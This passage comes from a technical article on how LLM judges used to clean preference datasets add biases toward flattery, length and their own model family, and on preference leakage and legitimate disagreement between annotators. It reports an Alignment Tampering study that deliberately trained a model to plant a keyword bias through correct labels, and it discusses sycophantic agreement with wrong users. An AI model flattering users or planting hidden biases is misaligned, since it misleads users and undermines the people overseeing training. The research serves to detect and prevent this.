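| Wrong labels | 80 (40%) | 80 (10%) | 160 (16%) |
| Wrong labels flagged | 24 | 64 | 88 |
| Correct labels flagged | 84 | 144 | 228 |
| Wrong labels left after removal | 56 of 92 (61%) | 16 of 592 (3%) | 72 of 684 (11%) |
| Wrong labels left after flipping | 140 (70%) | 160 (20%) | 300 (30%) |

Removal cuts the overall noise from 16% to 11%, which looks like a success. But most of the remaining flattery pairs now teach the model to flatter, because the judge discarded 84 of the 120 labels that favoured a correction. If the judge prefers the flattering response with probability $g$, removal multiplies the ratio of flattering to correcting labels by

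$$\frac{g}{1-g}$$

Here, 80 to 120 becomes 56 to 36. Any $g$ above 50% makes the problem worse, even if the judge was much better than the annotators on everything else.

### Agreeable responses in preference data

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for sycophancy in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. They define sycophancy as agreement where the situation calls for correction or doubt, so agreeing with a true claim doesn't count. A language model assessed each claim the user made, then rated the responses on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

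| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable | Only the preferred response wrongly agrees | Only the other response wrongly agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 6.6% | 6.5% |

The preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is in pairs where the user was right. It was stronger when Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In those pairs, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 23.4 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, the same gap was −2.3 points, meaning that the less agreeable response was preferred slightly more often. The 8.8% for HH-RLHF represents possible shared errors, since a response can wrongly agree with the user and still be the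 better of the two.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded responses that Gemini 3 Flash Preview had graded first. On the 14,201 pairs that all three graded, Gemini 3 Flash Preview found wrongful agreement in 42.1% of responses, Claude in 32.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30.6%. Cohen's kappa between any two graders was 0.39 to 0.52. It was lower, at 0.29 to 0.41, when they compared which response in a pair was more agreeable, and any two graders gave the same answer on 54% to 61% of pairs. Even so, all three found the preferred responses more agreeable on average in every dataset. Graders like these can show that a dataset leans towards agreement, but they are too unreliable to pick out individual labels for removal.

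### Testing a judge with matched pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature, such as flattery. A language model rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites keeps the side effects of rewriting from influencing the result. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

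People chose the flattering version about half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it about 75–85% of the time, so the 70% in the example above is plausible. The judges add most of this bias themselves. A bias towards lists looks more like one they share with the labels. In the training data of four reward models, the labels favoured the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. The reward models also favoured lists, and their preferences differed less from those of the people in the test on lists than on any other feature.

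The same test works for any judge. If the judge shows the same bias as people on matched pairs, it will miss the wrong labels that bias produced. If only the judge is biased, it will flag correct labels. Auditors can share the bias too, and those who like confident or flattering answers will pass labels that favor such answers. Auditors need the means to check facts, as Liu and colleagues' annotators had, and instructions that name the feature likely to sway them.

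The wording of the judge's prompt can strengthen its lean toward agreeing with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After reinforcement learning with 20 such sets of instructions, a small Llama model wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for instructions that favoured the opposite values. The team chose these 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement, and 20 random values had effects in both directions. Still, a cleaning prompt that asks for warmth or supportiveness should also put accuracy first.

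### Correct labels that teach a bias

A model can learn something unwanted from a preference dataset even when every label is right. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer prompts containing "can you" in two ways, either with a helpful answer that kept mentioning "AI" or with a poor one that didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each prompt, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses.

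In 41.2% of the resulting pairs, only the chosen response contained the keyword "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. DPO on these pairs raised the share of responses with the keyword from 19% to nearly 100%. When two responses were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it did not favor the word itself.

A second judge would not have helped. Gemini 3 Pro's and Claude Haiku 4.5's rankings of the four responses correlated only moderately with GPT-4.1's (Kendall's tau of 0.48 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement). But when GPT-4.1 ranked a biased response first and an unbiased one last, they agreed with it 99.8% and 99.4% of the time. Twenty people who labelled 1,000 of the prompts showed the same pattern. The models and the people were all right, because the biased responses were better.

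Cleaning can raise the share of such pairs in a dataset. If they make up 5% of it, and a judge flags none of them but 26% of the other pairs, they make up 6.6% once the flagged pairs are removed. In a test that mixed such pairs into HH-RLHF, 5% was enough to amplify the bias when a reward model trained on the mixture picked the best of several responses.

Hahm and colleagues built this model deliberately, and nobody knows how often ordinary training produces anything similar. The warning sign is a feature that isn't part of the criteria but appears much more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Deleting labels is the wrong fix because the labels are correct. It is more promising to add matched pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for their five features, and the share of pairs on which reward models disagreed with the human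 majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### Length bias

The best-known error that judges add is a bias towards longer answers. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of long answers to questions, GPT-4o contradicted the human choice 419 times, and in 248 of those cases (59%) it picked a long answer over a concise one. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that when annotators called a tie and the judge did not, judges picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Among the judges it tested, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses considerably more than people did, and Qwen2.5-7B slightly less.

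*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as a judge's accuracy when the longer response is better minus its accuracy when the shorter one is. On correctly labelled pairs, accuracy is one minus the false-flag rate, so an audit gives the same figure directly:

$$\text{length bias} = f_{\text{short}} - f_{\text{long}}$$

Here $f_{\text{short}}$ is the false-flag rate for labels that favour the shorter response, and $f_{\text{long}}$ is the rate for those that favour the longer one. Suppose all 1,000 labels in a dataset are correct, 600 of them favour the longer response, $f_{\text{short}}$ is 28% and $f_{\text{long}}$ is 12%. Removing the flagged labels then discards 112 that favour the shorter response and 72 that favour the longer one, which raises the share favouring the longer response from 60% to 65%.

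A judge may prefer longer responses because they are more complete, which is not an error, or simply because they are longer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) distinguishes these reasons using 50 pairs in which the longer version adds words but no facts, and other pairs in which the shorter version leaves something out. A judge that favors length alone would pick the longer version in both sets. Claude slightly preferred the unpadded version in the first set and picked the complete version in 96% of the second.

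### Favouring related models

Judges may also favour text from their own model family. Measuring this is harder than it sounds, because a judge that often picks its own family's responses may simply belong to a good family. The fix is to hold the responses fixed and change the judge:

$$\text{family lift} = W_{\text{same}} - \overline{W}_{\text{others}}$$

where $W_{\text{same}}$ is the win rate a judge gives its own family and $\overline{W}_{\text{others}}$ is the average win rate that judges from other families give those same responses.

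*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 9,312 judgments by Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models, none of which judged its own output. The Yi judge gave Yi's responses a win rate of 49.7%, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%, a lift of 7.6 percentage points. Qwen's lift was also 7.6 points, and the lifts for all four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. The more obvious method, comparing how a judge treats its own family and other families, had wrongly suggested a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, mainly because Qwen wrote the best responses and Yi the worst.

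Familiarity may explain much of a judge's bias toward text from its own model family. Judges assigned about twice the probability per token to such text, and the family effect shrank by 61% once Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference. Hiding the models' names therefore does little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, it removed only about 8% of the bias.

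Other studies find less self-preference. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports lifts of 3.8 points for Gemma and 2.6 for Llama, but −2.8 for Qwen. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family effect after subtracting human scores of the same answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of story constraints, which carry no writing style, and self-preference disappeared. It returned when the prompt labelled a selection as the judge's own, whether or not that was true, so model names are still worth hiding from the judge. The size of the lift depends on the judge and the task, and the lift matters most for datasets such as UltraFeedback, which compare responses from different models.

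### Preference leakage

Using GPT-4o as both cleaner and referee, as PrefCleanBench does, risks preference leakage, in which a judge overrates a model that has learned its tastes. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this by training two copies of Mistral-7B, one on data from GPT-4o and the other on data from Gemini 1.5. GPT-4o and Gemini then each compared the two students. If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives student $i$, and $\overline{W}_i$ is student $i$'s average over both judges, the leakage score is

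$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-\overline{W}_i}{\overline{W}_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-\overline{W}_j}{\overline{W}_j}\right]$$

When the averages are near 50%, a score of 5% means each judge gives its own student a win rate about 5 points higher than the other judge does.

| What links the judge to the student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the responses the student imitated | 23.6% |
| A model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% |
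| A model from a different series of the same family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only labelled pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to cleaning, because the judge chose between responses that other models had written. Cleaning should leak less than that row shows when the judge changes only a small share of the labels, and about as much when it flips every label it disagrees with. Leakage also varies between models. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the two judges, the score for imitation was about zero.

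The judges could not tell which responses came from their own students, but a small trained classifier could sort the responses by student with 82.4% accuracy. In a later test, rewriting the responses to remove their style roughly halved the score for the GPT and Gemini pair. The leak was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and larger on writing and programming.

### Labels that a language model made

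GPT-4 produced the labels in UltraFeedback, so a judge from the same model family may agree with them because it shares GPT-4's biases. Agreement from a judge in another family is better evidence that a label is correct.

Argilla, which makes data-labelling tools, sorted UltraFeedback's chosen responses by rating and found some with the top overall score of 10 but a highly negative written critique. It soon found hundreds of these, and later narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. Such a strong contradiction suggests a processing fault rather than a bad judgement by GPT-4. Argilla stopped relying on the overall score and built a new version of the dataset from the separate ratings for the four criteria. Comparing the stored fields takes almost no compute, so it should come before any call to a judge.

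Even without such faults, the label depends on how the dataset's makers combined the ratings. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 UltraFeedback pairs. Two general reward models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of them, but a scorer trained on safety agreed on only 45.2%. A judge that prioritized safety would flag more than half of this dataset, mostly because it applies a different standard.

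### When disagreement is not an error

Many labels the judge contradicts are legitimate opinions, and groups of careful annotators can differ. Jha compared two crowdworkers with two experts on each pair in MultiPref. On the 2,885 pairs where the members of each group agreed with each other, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The two experts disagreed with each other on half of all pairs in the dataset.

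The six models in MultiPref ranked the same whether the labels came from experts or crowdworkers, because the differences between the groups largely cancelled out in the averages. Those differences don't cancel out in cleaning, which acts on one label at a time. If experts made the labels and crowdworkers audited them, at least some of the "errors" would be differences between the two groups.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagree. They found opposing preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, including pairs left out of HelpSteer2's public version because of high disagreement. They then read samples and recorded the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

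| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

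Annotators can prefer different responses without either preference being a mistake. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response takes 356 words to go through the factors, and the other takes 53 to say that it depends on the person. Reward models favoured one response about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, so a large difference in reward doesn't show that people agree.

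Removing minority judgments harms the people who hold them. Suppose 20 of 100 annotators prefer short answers to questions like the necklace one, and a judge sides with the majority 80% of the time. Removing the pairs where the judge disagrees with the label leaves 64 labels for the long answer and 4 for the short one, so the minority's share falls from 20% to 6%. A model trained on the remaining labels gets little evidence that anyone wanted short answers. The same can happen to people who want a clarifying question before an answer, or who have stricter views about what a model should refuse. Removal can also harm experts, because Jha's judges sided more with crowdworkers.

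The annotators most at risk are also the hardest for a judge to predict. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models predict individual annotators' choices on HH-RLHF prompts. Showing a model the annotator's earlier choices and reasons raised accuracy by up to 9.9 points, but annotators who diverged from the consensus remained harder to predict.

Differences in taste can't justify every label, such as a preference for advice to ask a dog what it wants for Christmas. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24% of the disagreements in the table, and some annotators probably failed to notice them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, by Huang, Zong and colleagues, estimates how reliable each annotator is, infers the most likely true label and gives more weight to pairs with strong agreement. It reports better-aligned models than standard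 methods produce. This is a sensible way to handle careless annotators, but it also rates careful annotators as less reliable if they belong to a minority.

A data cleaner can separate many of these cases by having the judge explain its preference. If the chosen response contains a false statement or ignores the question, the label is a candidate for removal or flipping. If the judge objects only to length, format or tone, the label should stay unless it conflicts with the dataset's criteria. Keeping each annotator's label, rather than just the majority's, helps show whether a flagged label is one person's mistake or a view that several people hold.

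### Comparing the data before and after

Most errors the judge adds leave detectable signs in the cleaned dataset. The comparisons below require only the original data, the cleaned data, and whatever the dataset records about each pair.

| Compare before and after cleaning | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Share of pairs whose chosen response is longer | The share rises, or the judge mostly flags labels that favour short responses |
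| Win rate of each source model | Models related to the judge gain |
| Number of pairs and flag rate by topic | A topic shrinks much more than the rest |
| Flag rate by annotator or annotator group | The judge flags one group much more often |

With 2,000 pairs in each group and a flag rate near 25%, chance will rarely produce a difference of more than 3 points between two groups. A larger gap may mean that one group really has more wrong labels, so people should relabel some flagged pairs from the groups that changed most. If they agree with the flags, the shift is an improvement.

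Rebalancing the data can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the data by length lowered a reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response for good reason.

A judge from another model family should then rejudge a sample of flagged and unflagged pairs. It should be unrelated to the models that wrote the responses, made the labels or will evaluate the trained model, as far as their origins are known. If a flag disappears with the new judge, it may reflect the first judge's bias. The remaining flags deserve more trust, but Kohli found that errors correlate even between models from different companies. The comparisons in the table also won't reveal a bias that the annotators and every judge share. To detect a shared bias, the data cleaner needs the matched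 pairs and auditors who can check the facts.
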